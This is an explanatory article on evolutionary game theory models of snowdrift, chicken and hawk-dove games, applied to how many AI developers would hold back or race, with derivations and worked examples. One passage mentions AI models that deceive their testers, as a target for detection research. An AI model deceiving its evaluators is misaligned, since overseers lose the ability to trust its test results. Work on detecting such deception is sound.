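# Evolutionary models of many-player snowdrift games and the mix of restrainers and racers they predict

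## What a snowdrift game is and what evolutionary models add

A snowdrift game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Someone has to do a job that benefits everyone but burdens whoever does it, so each player would rather somebody else did it. Economists and political scientists often call the game chicken, and biologists call it hawk-dove. An evolutionary model follows a population of players over time, as ways of playing that have higher payoffs become more common. For the snowdrift game, these models predict a lasting mixture of players who do the job and players who leave it to others, in proportions determined by the payoffs.

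The same question arises for artificial intelligence. Suppose that several AI developers can each race ahead or hold back, for instance by delaying a powerful model until they have tested it properly. Holding back hurts the developer that does it, but if it averts a disaster, everyone benefits, including those who raced. Will some developers of each kind persist, and how many? A snowdrift model can predict how many, provided that the race has the payoffs of a snowdrift game and developers change course in roughly the way the model assumes. From here on, a *restrainer* is a player who holds back at a loss to itself, and a *racer* is a player who does not hold back. Most of the literature calls them cooperators and defectors, or doves and hawks.

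### The two drivers

Two drivers heading home in opposite directions meet a snowdrift that blocks the road. Each can get out and shovel or stay in the car. A clear road is worth b to each driver, and clearing it takes total effort c, with b greater than c. If both shovel, they split the work and each gets b − c/2. A driver who shovels alone gets b − c, while the other gets the full b. If neither shovels, both stay stuck and get 0. *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2008) extends this game to larger groups.

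Let b = 1 and c = 0.5. A driver who expects the other to shovel does better by sitting still, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0.75. A driver who expects the other to sit still does better by shoveling, for a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0. Each player's best choice depends on what the other does, and *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (Fontanari and Santos, 2024) presents this as the central idea of the game.

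A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by departing alone. The snowdrift game has three. Two of them are lopsided: one driver shovels and the other sits. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other does the work, and nothing in the payoffs settles which it will be. In the remaining equilibrium both drivers randomize. If a driver shovels with probability x, the other earns x(b − c/2) + (1 − x)(b − c) on average by shoveling and xb by staying in the car. The two are equal when

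x = (b − c)/(b − c/2),

which is 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, in the example. Only the cost-to-benefit ratio r = c/b matters, because the same formula can take the form (1 − r)/(1 − r/2). At r = 0.1 the probability of shoveling is about 95%, and at r = 0.9 it is about 18%.

At the mixed equilibrium, each driver sits still a third of the time, so both sit still in one meeting out of nine and the road stays blocked. Whenever at least one of them shovels, the pair earns 2b − c between them, whoever does the work. The meetings where neither shovels therefore account for the whole drop in average payoff from 0.75 to 0.67. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, class the game as a social dilemma because a population at the mix earns less than a population of restrainers would. If the blocked road stands for a disaster, the one-in-nine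 chance that nobody shovels deserves at least as much attention as the two-thirds share of restrainers.

### Chicken, hawk-dove and two games that resemble them

Game theorists label the four payoffs T, R, S and P. A racer who meets a restrainer gets T, the temptation. Two restrainers who meet each get R, the reward. A restrainer who meets a racer gets S, the sucker's payoff, and two racers who meet each get P, the punishment. In the snowdrift game, T > R > S > P.

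Chicken has the same ordering. Two drivers speed toward each other, and swerving is the restrained choice. A driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, next best when both swerve, worse by swerving alone, and worst in a crash. In hawk-dove, two animals contest a resource worth V. Two doves share it and get V/2 each. A dove that meets a hawk retreats and gets 0, while the hawk gets V. Two hawks fight, and one suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C. Because C is greater than V, each hawk's average payoff, (V − C)/2, is negative.

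Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, treat the three games as mathematically equivalent. They share an ordering, and therefore the existence of a mix, but the position of the mix depends on the sizes of the payoffs. For any game with this ordering the share of restrainers is

x = (S − P)/[(S − P) + (T − R)].

Here S − P is what a player gains by restraining next to a racer, and T − R is what a player gains by racing next to a restrainer. In hawk-dove, the formula gives a dove share of 1 − V/C. Someone who knows only that an AI race is "like chicken" knows that a mix exists, but not whether 5% or 95% of it is restrainers.

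The snowdrift game is easy to confuse with the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* describes a family of games that includes all three. In these games, two restrainers do better than two racers, a racer does better than the restrainer it meets, and every player prefers a partner who restrains.

| Game | Payoff ordering | Best reply to a restrainer | Best reply to a racer | Where a large population ends up |
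|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift (chicken, hawk-dove) | T > R > S > P | Race | Restrain | A stable mix |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | All racers |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Restrain | Race | All restrainers or all racers, depending on the start |

The prisoner's dilemma differs from the snowdrift game only in the order of S and P. A lone restrainer in the prisoner's dilemma bears the cost and gets nothing back, so it would have done better to race as well. Doebeli and Hauert note that the snowdrift story becomes a prisoner's dilemma when c is between b and 2b. The road is then worth clearing together but not alone.

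The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. In Szabó and Fáth's version, two stag hunters get 3 each, two hare hunters get 1 each, and when the hunters choose differently, the hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter gets 0. With these payoffs, the tipping point is one half. A population with more stag hunters than that moves toward all stag hunters, and one with fewer moves toward all hare hunters.

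### Why rarity keeps both kinds of player in business

An evolutionary model replaces the two drivers with a large population whose members meet in random pairs, with x as the share who are restrainers. When almost everyone races, racers usually meet other racers and earn nothing, while a rare restrainer clears the road alone and earns 0.5, so restraint spreads. When almost everyone restrains, restrainers earn about 0.75, but a rare racer nearly always meets someone willing to shovel and earns about 1, so racing spreads. Each strategy does best when few others use it, so neither can drive the other out.

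The *gain function* puts this in one line. It is the average payoff of restrainers minus that of racers at a given x:

gain(x) = (b − c) − x(b − c/2) = 0.5 − 0.75x.

Restrainers' payoff advantage over racers falls in a straight line from 0.5, when there are no restrainers, to −0.25, when everyone is a restrainer. It reaches zero when restrainers make up 2/3 of the population. The mix is stable at that point because if the share of restrainers drops below 2/3, they earn more than racers and their share recovers, and if it rises above 2/3, racers earn more and it falls back.

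Living cells can face the same incentives. A tutorial on EvoLudo, Christoph Hauert's collection of interactive game models, describes cells that use resources to make an enzyme that produces food they need to survive. Other cells can eat the food without making the enzyme. A cell with no producers around it is still better off making the enzyme, even if others eat some of the food, because otherwise it has nothing to eat.

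The two lopsided equilibria have no counterpart in this population, as Szabó and Fáth point out. Players meet at random, and nothing marks one of them as the driver who shovels. Fixed roles would bring the lopsided outcomes back. Hawk-dove has two equilibria in which players choose without randomizing, but in both of them the players do different things. The lack of roles therefore explains why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) says that the game has none.

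### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Biologists came to this way of thinking by asking why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. Males of many snake species, for example, wrestle each other without using their fangs. The usual explanation in the early 1970s was that limited fighting preserves the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, looked instead for an advantage to the individual. To do this, they defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that no rare alternative can outperform once most of a population uses it.

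Write E(I, J) for the expected payoff to a player of strategy I who meets a player of strategy J. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I)
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J)

The second line deals with ties, where a newcomer does just as well as the incumbents. Such a newcomer can become common by luck until newcomers start meeting each other. The incumbents then have to do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other.

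In the snowdrift game, neither "always restrain" nor "always race" passes the test, because a rare player of the opposite kind earns more than the incumbents. The mixed strategy of shoveling with probability 2/3 ties with every alternative on the first line of the test, so the result depends on the second. Against newcomers who shovel with probability q, the incumbents' advantage is 0.75 × (2/3 − q)², which is positive for every q other than 2/3, so the mixed strategy passes.

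A population can also reach the same proportions if two thirds of its members always restrain and one third always race, which Szabó and Fáth call an evolutionarily stable *state*. The average payoffs are the same, but for three particular companies this forecast means that two always hold back and one never does, rather than each holding back two times out of three.

The two-strategy hawk-dove game simplifies Maynard Smith and Price's model, which simulated five ways of fighting, with 2,000 contests for each pairing. The five included Mouse, which retreats from any dangerous attack, and Hawk, which always attacks dangerously. The average payoffs for these two have the snowdrift ordering: 80 for a Hawk against a Mouse, 29 for each of two Mice, 19.5 for a Mouse against a Hawk and −19.5 for each of two Hawks. A population with only these two strategies would settle at about 43% Mouse. With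 all five, Maynard Smith and Price expected mainly Retaliators and Prober-Retaliators, which usually fight by convention and answer a dangerous attack in kind. So a stable mix of two strategies may not last once a third is available, and "hold back as long as the others do" is an obvious third strategy for an AI developer.

### The replicator equation and its two readings

Evolutionary stability is a test that a strategy passes or fails, and it leaves open how a population gets there. The *replicator equation*, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, describes the movement. For two strategies it is

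dx/dt = x × (restrainers' average payoff − population's average payoff) = x(1 − x) × gain(x).

The left side is the speed at which the share of restrainers changes. A strategy grows faster the more players already use it and the further its payoff exceeds the average. With the example's payoffs and x = 0.2, restrainers average 0.55 and racers 0.2, so the share rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.056. At x = 0.9 it falls at a rate of about 0.016. The share settles at 2/3. It also stays constant at 0 and 1, but only because the missing strategy has no users from whom it could spread. Adding a few restrainers to a population of racers is enough to start the share rising toward 2/3. The unit of time has no fixed length, so the equation shows which way the share moves and where it settles, but not how long that takes.

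In the biological reading, payoffs are numbers of offspring, and offspring inherit their parents' strategy. In the social learning reading, players occasionally compare their payoff with that of someone chosen at random. If the other person earned more, the player switches to that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this copying rule produces the replicator equation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Fontanari and Santos interpret their model as social learning, which is the only one of the two readings that can apply to companies. It assumes that developers imitate whoever is doing well, though they might instead work out their best reply for themselves.

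Szabó and Fáth list the equation's other assumptions: the players are very numerous, have identical payoffs, meet at random, revise their strategies much less often than they play, all revise by the same rule, and care little about the future. The first assumption does not hold for a handful of AI developers.

### Group size and population size

An evolutionary model of a many-player snowdrift game has two sizes. The *group size*, N, is the number of players whose choices determine one another's payoffs. The *population size*, Z, is the number of players from whom groups are drawn and among whom strategies spread. In one set of simulations, Zheng and colleagues used a population of 2,000 and groups of 2, 3, 5 or 10. At each step, their program picked a player, put it in a group with N − 1 others chosen at random, and calculated its payoff. It did the same for a second player, and the first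 could then copy the second's strategy if the second had earned more. With N = 5, a player's payoff depended on the choices of four others in its group, but the player could copy any of the other 1,999 in the population.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Zheng and colleagues write N_all for the population size, while *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* uses Z and at one point also calls it the "group size". Before applying a result to AI, it helps to check which number it refers to. If five developers together determine whether a disaster happens, N = 5. Z is also 5 if they learn only from each other, but larger if they also copy companies outside the race. In the replicator equation, Z is infinite and x can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas the share of restrainers among five developers can change only in steps of one fifth.

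## Writing down the payoffs and testing whether the race is a snowdrift game

To forecast a mix, a modeller first has to give each kind of player a payoff in every possible group. Five developers require ten payoffs, one for a restrainer and one for a racer for each number of others who hold back, from 0 to 4. The rest of the calculation is mechanical, so the quality of the forecast depends on these payoffs.

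### What the modeller has to decide

The group is the N developers whose choices affect one another's payoffs, so it excludes any laboratory too far behind to cause a disaster or win customers.

The model also needs an exact definition of holding back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause the development of superintelligence completely or continue with ordinary precautions and a 15% risk of catastrophe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms choose any speed between a standstill and a full race. Hovi (1986) warns in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision* that results from two-choice models do not always carry over to situations where people choose how much to contribute. The game also depends on the kind of act being modelled, so different games could describe the same companies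 in the same year. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety scenarios, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

The payoffs also depend on whether the benefit of restraint shrinks as more developers share it. Hovi separates goods that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, such as a lighthouse, from goods that people use up, such as a pie. An averted disaster is the first kind of good, because it is worth as much to each of fifty developers as to each of five. A profitable market is more like the second. In *Group size effects in social evolution*, Peña and Nöldeke (2018) also mention goods that only contributors can use and others that only free riders can use. If customers leave a developer that has paused, for example, only racers gain them.

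A benefit can also arrive gradually or all at once. Hovi quotes Taylor and Ward's 1982 article on many-player chicken, "Chickens, Whales and Lumpy Goods", which describes how lakes, rivers and fisheries withstand exploitation up to a critical level, beyond which their value collapses. If AI risk has a critical level, the payoffs depend on how many developers must hold back to keep the risk below it.

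The last decision is who pays, and whether restrainers split the cost. One of Zheng and colleagues' examples is a bridge for a small remote community. The bridge's total cost is fixed, so a second contributor halves what the first one pays. Safety research may work the same way if two developers can each do half of it. The cost of a delay isn't split, because two developers that each hold back a model for six months each lose six months of sales.

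### The gain from switching to restraint

The *gain from switching*, dₖ, is a player's payoff from restraining minus their payoff from racing when exactly k of the other players restrain. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) based a general test on it in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*.

Zheng and colleagues' many-player snowdrift game is a good place to start. It extends the two drivers' payoffs to N players: one restrainer is enough to do the job, and any others share the cost equally. A player therefore still gains b − c by restraining when nobody else does. If k others already restrain, it gets b − c/(k + 1) by joining them and b by racing. So

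- d₀ = b − c
- dₖ = −c/(k + 1) for every k from 1 to N − 1.

With b = 1, c = 0.5 and five players, a player's gain from restraining is 0.5, −0.25, −0.17, −0.125 or −0.1 when zero, one, two, three or four others restrain, respectively. Restraining therefore benefits a player only when no one else restrains. Otherwise it brings a loss, which shrinks as more players share c.

The race passes the snowdrift test if the gain from switching to restraint is positive when nobody else restrains and negative once enough others do. The test works because the gain function is an average of the gains in the list, weighted by how likely a player is to have 0, 1, 2 or more restrainers in its group. When restrainers are rare, almost every player has none in its group, so the gain function has the sign of d₀ and restraint spreads. Racing spreads when nearly everyone restrains, because the gain function then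 has the sign of the last number in the list. Peña and colleagues show that between these extremes the gain function cannot change sign more often than the list does, so a single change from plus to minus in the list guarantees exactly one stable mix.

A modeller can run this test without solving the equation for the mix, which often has no general algebraic solution in groups larger than five. A list that starts positive and ends negative still guarantees a stable mix if it changes sign three times, but there may be two stable mixes with a tipping point between them.

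Taylor and Ward proposed a similar condition for players who choose how much to contribute, as *The Risks of a Reputation for Toughness* (1987) reports. The more one player is known to contribute, the less another should want to.

### When the race fails the test

If every gain from switching is negative, racing is always the better choice and restrainers disappear. As with the two drivers, this happens when the effort of doing the job outweighs its value to one player. It can also happen when each restrainer achieves too little. Suppose each restrainer makes the world safer by an amount worth 0.1 to every developer, and gives up 0.5 to do so. The gain from switching is then −0.4 however many others restrain. This is the many-player prisoner's dilemma that economists call the linear public goods game. The single-round payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI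 Race Experiment* (2026) also fail the test, because unsafe development gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

If the gain from restraint goes from negative to positive as more of the others restrain, players want to match one another. Hovi borrows the example of a quiet Sunday morning in the suburbs, which a single neighbor can ruin, just as any one developer could wreck a moratorium that needs everyone. If all five developers must restrain and each gives up 0.5 to do so, restraint loses 0.5 unless the other four all restrain, when it gains 0.5. As in the two-player stag hunt, the population ends up all restrainers or all racers. When success takes several restrainers but not everyone, the gain goes from negative to positive and back to negative, which can produce both a tipping point and a stable mix.

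Developers who differ from one another need separate lists. Roussel and colleagues calculate, for a leading state and a lagging one, how costly a loss of control over superintelligence must be before each prefers to pause. They do this once for a rival that pauses and once for a rival that races, and they find four possible situations:

- both states pause
- both race
- either matching outcome is stable
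- the leader pauses while the laggard races.

None of the four is a snowdrift game between equals, in which either state could be the one that pauses. The fourth has one restrainer and one racer, but the states' unequal positions determine which is which. A forecaster who knows which state leads can therefore predict their roles without a population model.

### Three games with the same numbers

The *volunteer's dilemma* is one of two close variants of the shared-cost game. One restrainer is still enough, but every restrainer bears the full cost. In Hovi's example, several people on a dock see someone about to drown. One rescuer is enough, and a second would get wet without helping. A player's gain from switching to restraint is b − c if nobody else restrains and −c otherwise.

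The other relative is the many-player hawk-dove game that Wei Chen and colleagues introduced in *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* (2017). The rules are those of the two-player game, with a resource worth R: doves retreat from any hawk, and hawks fight one another. A group with h hawks leaves each of them with

[R − (h − 1) × injury cost]/h.

Only when there are no hawks do the doves share the resource, for R/N each. The harm that hawks do falls on one another.

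The table gives the gains from switching for groups of five, with a benefit or resource of 1 and a cost of restraint or injury of 0.5. The last row gives the stable share of restrainers in a large population.

| Others who restrain | Shared cost | Fixed cost (volunteer's dilemma) | Hawk-dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.50 | 0.125 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.125 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
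| 4 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| Stable share of restrainers | 26% | 16% | 41% |

All three games pass the test. Peña and colleagues prove that when one restrainer is enough, there is exactly one stable mix however the restrainers divide the cost, provided that every restrainer bears some cost and the benefit exceeds the cost to a lone restrainer.

The cost rule changes the mix of restrainers and racers, and it changes the risk of disaster even more. If developers split the cost, 26% are restrainers, and a random group of five contains none about 22% of the time. If each bears the cost in full, 16% are restrainers, and that figure rises to about 42%. A forecaster who assumes a split cost when each developer bears it in full will therefore underestimate the chance of disaster by about half.

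In the hawk-dove game, restraint is advantageous for a different reason. A dove does no job for anyone, but it avoids injury and so does better than a hawk in a crowded fight, where a fifth hawk among four others would end up with −0.2. Chen and colleagues found that doves survive only when the injury cost exceeds R/(N − 1), which is 0.25 for groups of five, because below that level even a crowded fight is worth joining. Above it, the share of doves rises with the injury cost. The share also rises with group size, because larger groups put more hawks into each fight, whereas in the shared-cost game larger groups lower the share of restrainers. Chen and colleagues conclude that hawk-dove and the snowdrift game are equivalent only for two players.

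In another version of the model, doves can drive the hawks out, at a cost to themselves, if they make up a large enough fraction of the group. Depending on the costs and the fraction required, the population could become all doves, could have a tipping point between all doves and all hawks, or could settle at either a mix or all doves.

In the AI race, hawk-dove payoffs fit losses that only racers suffer, such as those from a price war. They do not fit a disaster that harms everyone, because a dove in this game is never hurt by the hawks' fight. Using them to model a shared catastrophe is therefore a mistake, even though the test gives a stable mix.

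### Is one restrainer enough?

The shared-cost game and the volunteer's dilemma both assume that a single restrainer secures the whole benefit. Among AI developers, this is most plausible when restraint means producing something the others can use. Suppose one company takes staff off its next product to develop a reliable way of detecting models that deceive their testers, and then publishes the method. Everyone can benefit, and a second company would gain little by repeating the work. But the other companies still have to adopt the method. If using it slows them down, adopting it is also a form of restraint, and the modeller has to work out the gains from switching for that choice too.

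A pause by one developer is much less likely to be enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm has moved ahead of safety research. The risk does not change if the trailing firm stops, and if the leader stops, it falls only until the rival overtakes the leader.

The equilibria depend on the level of risk. At low risk, both firms race. At intermediate risk, racing is an equilibrium, and so is "pacing", in which firms that are level with each other advance no faster than safety research. At high risk, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. None of these cases is a snowdrift game, in which a firm does best by pacing against a racer and racing against a firm that paces.

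In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, at intermediate risk, a leader that slows down alone until its rival catches up, and then resumes racing, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. The pacing equilibrium can look like a mix of restrainers and racers until the two firms draw level, since the leader may slow down while the firm behind it races. The firms in this model count a disaster only as lost profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to society.

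With more developers, a lone restrainer may achieve even less. Suppose there are five developers, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster if it races, and a disaster would lower every developer's payoff by 1. The chance of disaster is 41% if all five race and 34% if one holds back. The first restrainer therefore removes about 7 percentage points of risk, while the last removes 10. If holding back lowers a developer's own payoff by 0.08, its gain from switching to restraint is −0.014, −0.007, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.02, depending on whether zero, one, two, three or four others are already holding back. The gains go from negative to positive, so this is a matching game. Peña and colleagues show that this pattern arises whenever restraint lowers each restrainer's payoff by a fixed amount and each additional restrainer adds more to the benefit than the one before, unless that amount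 is so small or so large that everyone makes the same choice anyway.

A small change to the example turns it into a snowdrift game. The more rivals hold back, the more a developer may give up by joining them, because a lone racer could have the market to itself. If the cost of restraint rises in equal steps from 0.05 when all the others race to 0.15 when they all restrain, the gain from switching to restraint starts at 0.016 and falls to −0.05, changing sign once. A large population would settle at about 22% restrainers, close to the 26% of the shared-cost game. This mix exists because racing alone is so profitable. The restrainers do little to prevent disaster, since its chance would still be 33%, compared with 41% if everyone raced.

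Whether one restrainer is enough also affects how developers should bargain. In two-player chicken, a player with a reputation for never giving way makes the other more likely to give way. *The Risks of a Reputation for Toughness* shows that in many-player chicken the same reputation can, under some conditions, make the others less likely to cooperate. When a single contribution secures the benefit, the reputation still makes the others more likely to contribute. A developer that vows to race whatever happens, hoping a rival will hold back, therefore takes less risk if one rival's restraint would be enough.

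## Computing the stable mix in a large population

The signs of the gains from switching show whether a stable mix exists, but not where it lies. For the shared-cost game, Zheng and colleagues derived an equation that locates the mix from the group size N and the cost-to-benefit ratio r. The 26% figure for five players with r = 0.5 comes from this equation.

### From payoffs to averages

As before, each restrainer in a group with n restrainers gets b − c/n, while a racer gets b if anyone in the group restrains and 0 otherwise.

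Groups form at random from a very large population in which a share x of the players restrain. Each of a player's N − 1 companions is then a restrainer with probability x, whatever the others are, just as each toss of a biased coin is independent of the rest. The probability that exactly j of them restrain is the binomial probability

p(j) = C(N − 1, j) xʲ (1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹⁻ʲ,

where C(N − 1, j) is the number of ways to pick j players out of N − 1. The average payoff of a restrainer, f_C, and that of a racer, f_D, weight each possible payoff by this probability:

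- f_C = sum over j from 0 to N − 1 of p(j) × [b − c/(j + 1)]
- f_D = sum over j from 1 to N − 1 of p(j) × b

C and D stand for "cooperator" and "defector". The restrainer's cost is c/(j + 1) because it shares the work with the j other restrainers.

Both sums have short forms. A racer gets nothing only if all its companions race too, which happens with probability (1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹, so

f_D = b[1 − (1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹].

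A restrainer always gets b and pays some part of c. To find the average part, consider whole groups. A group pays c once if anyone in it restrains, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)ᴺ. The cost per player therefore averages c[1 − (1 − x)ᴺ]/N. Only a share x of the players pay anything, so the cost per restrainer is that amount divided by x:

f_C = b − c[1 − (1 − x)ᴺ]/(Nx).

### The equilibrium condition

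The replicator equation for this game is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D). Apart from x = 0 and x = 1, where one of the strategies is missing, the share of restrainers stays constant only if f_C = f_D. Setting the two short forms equal and canceling b from both sides gives

b(1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹ = c[1 − (1 − x)ᴺ]/(Nx).

Multiplying both sides by Nx/b and moving everything to the left gives Zheng and colleagues' condition:

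r(1 − x)ᴺ + Nx(1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹ − r = 0.

As in the two-driver game, the benefit and the cost affect the stable mix only through r. The population size does not appear because the replicator equation assumes an infinite population.

Solving this equation by computer may return x = 0, which always satisfies it, but only because both sides were multiplied by x. The two payoffs are not equal at x = 0, since a lone restrainer in a population of racers would earn b − c and the racers 0. The equation has exactly one other solution between 0 and 1, which is the stable mix.

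The condition also has a plain meaning. The term Nx(1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹ is the probability that a group contains exactly one restrainer, and 1 − (1 − x)ᴺ is the probability that it contains at least one. The condition therefore holds when

r = (probability of exactly one restrainer)/(probability of at least one restrainer).

At the stable mix, then, r equals the fraction of successful groups in which one player does the job alone. If restraint is a small burden, with r = 0.1, restrainers are so common that nine in ten successful groups have two or more. At r = 0.9, nine in ten have only one, who carries the full burden.

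With N = 2 the condition should give back the answer for the two drivers. It becomes r(1 − x)² + 2x(1 − x) − r = 0, which multiplies out to

x[2 − 2r − x(2 − r)] = 0.

Discarding x = 0 leaves x = (2 − 2r)/(2 − r). This equals the two-player formula, (1 − r)/(1 − r/2). At r = 0.5, x is 2/3.

### Five players, with a cost of half the benefit

Let N = 5, b = 1 and c = 0.5. The condition is now

0.5(1 − x)⁵ + 5x(1 − x)⁴ − 0.5 = 0.

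The equation is easiest to solve by trial and error. The left side is 0.073 at x = 0.2 and −0.056 at x = 0.3, so the solution lies between them. At 0.25 the left side is 0.014, and at 0.27 it is −0.013. Narrowing the range further gives x = 0.2606, or about 26%.

The original sums confirm the result. The table shows what a player can expect from its four companions when 26% of the population restrains.

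| Companions who restrain | Probability | Restrainer's payoff | Racer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.9% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 22.3% | 0.83 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 0.875 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.90 | 1 |
| Average payoff | | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Restrainers and racers get the same average payoff at this point, but racers take more risk. A restrainer always gets at least 0.5, while a racer gets nothing three times in ten and everything otherwise. A developer that especially feared the worst outcome would therefore prefer restraint. The model includes such caution only if the modeller builds it into the payoffs.

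### Why the share returns to 26%

*Evolution of cooperation in well-mixed N-person snowdrift games* (Chan, Yin and colleagues, 2008) describes the equilibrium as a balance between the cost of contributing to the common task and the risk of refusing to. In the equation f_C = f_D, the risk is b(1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹, the benefit that a racer loses on average because nobody else in its group restrains. The cost is c[1 − (1 − x)ᴺ]/(Nx), a restrainer's average share of the work. The gain function is the risk minus the cost.

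| Share of restrainers | Risk of refusing | Cost of contributing | Gain from restraint | Direction of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.25 | Rises |
| 20% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 | Rises |
| 26% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | Constant |
| 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.10 | Falls |
| 80% | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.12 | Falls |

Both the risk and the cost shrink as restrainers become more common, but the risk shrinks much faster. When 10% of the population are restrainers, a racer has a 66% chance of having no restrainer to rely on, and restraint is worth its cost. At 40%, that chance falls to 13%, while a restrainer still bears an average cost of 0.23. The net gain from restraint is positive below 26% and negative above it, so the population tends to return to 26% after a disturbance in either direction.

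The signs of the gains from switching imply that all-restrainer and all-racer populations are unstable, so the population reaches the same final mix from any starting mix that includes both strategies.

Chan and colleagues also found exact formulas for how the share changes over time in groups of two and three, and solved the equation numerically for larger groups.

### A stable mix can be a poor outcome

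At the stable mix, players earn 0.70 on average. If everyone restrained, they would each pay a fifth of the cost and earn 0.90. Fontanari and Santos give the population's average payoff at any share of restrainers as

(b − c/N)[1 − (1 − x)ᴺ].

The first factor is the average payoff in a group that does the job, which is the same however many restrainers the group has. The second is the probability that a group does the job. As with the two drivers, the entire loss of 0.20 therefore comes from the groups in which nobody restrains, which are 22% of groups in this example.

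In this game the average payoff rises with every increase in restraint, but only because the players split the cost. In the volunteer's dilemma, where each restrainer bears the full cost of 0.5, universal restraint gives everyone 0.5, the same as the average in the stable mix, where 16% restrain. The average peaks at 0.72 when 44% restrain. Beyond that share, additional restrainers mostly duplicate the work of others in their group.

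Average payoff also doesn't measure how often the job fails. In the volunteer's dilemma, universal restraint and the stable mix have the same average payoff, but the job never fails under universal restraint and fails in 42% of groups at the mix. If a failure also harms people outside the game, as an AI disaster would, the players' average payoff is the wrong measure of how good the outcome is.

### Simulated players who copy one another

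Zheng and colleagues checked their equation against their simulations, in which players copy one another. A player who has earned less than another player chosen at random adopts that player's strategy with a probability equal to the difference in their payoffs divided by b.

The simulations with 2,000 players started from randomly assigned strategies and ran for 100,000 steps, which gave each player about 50 chances to switch. Each result was the average of 100 runs. Another set used 5,000 players and ran for ten million steps, or about 2,000 chances per player. These simulations used r values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and each result was the average of ten runs. In both sets, the share of restrainers agreed well with the equation.

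This agreement needed explaining because the equation compares average payoffs, whereas a simulated player sees the result of a single game, which depends heavily on luck. Fontanari and Santos called finding a sounder mathematical justification an open problem. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, then gave an elementary but non-rigorous proof that this kind of copying turns into the replicator equation as the population grows.

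The five-player example shows why luck cancels out. Suppose a restrainer compares itself with a racer at the stable mix. The racer got a payoff of 1 in 70% of cases, which is 0.30 more than the restrainer's average, so the restrainer switches with probability 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. When a racer compares itself with a restrainer, the racer got a payoff of 0 in 30% of cases, which is 0.70 less than the restrainer's average, so it switches with probability 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Switches in the two directions balance, so the share of restrainers stays the same.

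This cancellation requires the chance of copying to be proportional to the difference in payoffs. Fontanari shows that the replicator equation no longer follows under other copying rules, such as the popular Fermi rule, an S-shaped response that allows players to copy someone who earned less. The simulations confirm the algebra and show that a few thousand players are enough for the infinite-population equation to work well. They are not evidence that companies behave this way, because the simulated players follow a copying rule that leads to the equation.

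Fontanari's proof also sets the equation's time scale. With b = 1 and Zheng and colleagues' copying rule, one unit of time is the period in which each player has, on average, one chance to copy someone. In the five-player example, a small departure from 26% takes about three and a half units to halve. If developers reconsidered their policy once a year, half of a disturbance would remain after about three and a half years, and the payoffs might well have changed by then. A forecast of the stable mix is therefore useful only if players revise their choices much faster than the game changes.

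### Two meanings of "26% restrain"

Like the 2/3 in the two-driver game, the 26% could mean that about a quarter of the players always restrain or that every player restrains about a quarter of the time. Zheng and colleagues' equation describes the first case. Each player has one strategy at any moment, and x is the fraction of players whose strategy is to restrain.

The calculation gives the same number if every player randomizes. A player who meets strangers at random faces a probability x that each one restrains, whether a share x of them always restrain or each restrains with probability x. The binomial sums therefore balance at the same point. Peña and colleagues note that the gain function can also describe a population whose members all restrain with the same probability, with that probability evolving over time. This population has the same resting point but may approach it at a different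 speed.

Even in Zheng and colleagues' simulations, players keep switching between restraint and racing. At the five-player mix, a restrainer picks a racer as its model 74% of the time and then switches with probability 0.21, so it gives up restraint at roughly one in every six opportunities. A racer takes up restraint at about one in eighteen. Because there are nearly three times as many racers as restrainers, the switches cancel out and the number of restrainers stays at the level the equation predicts.

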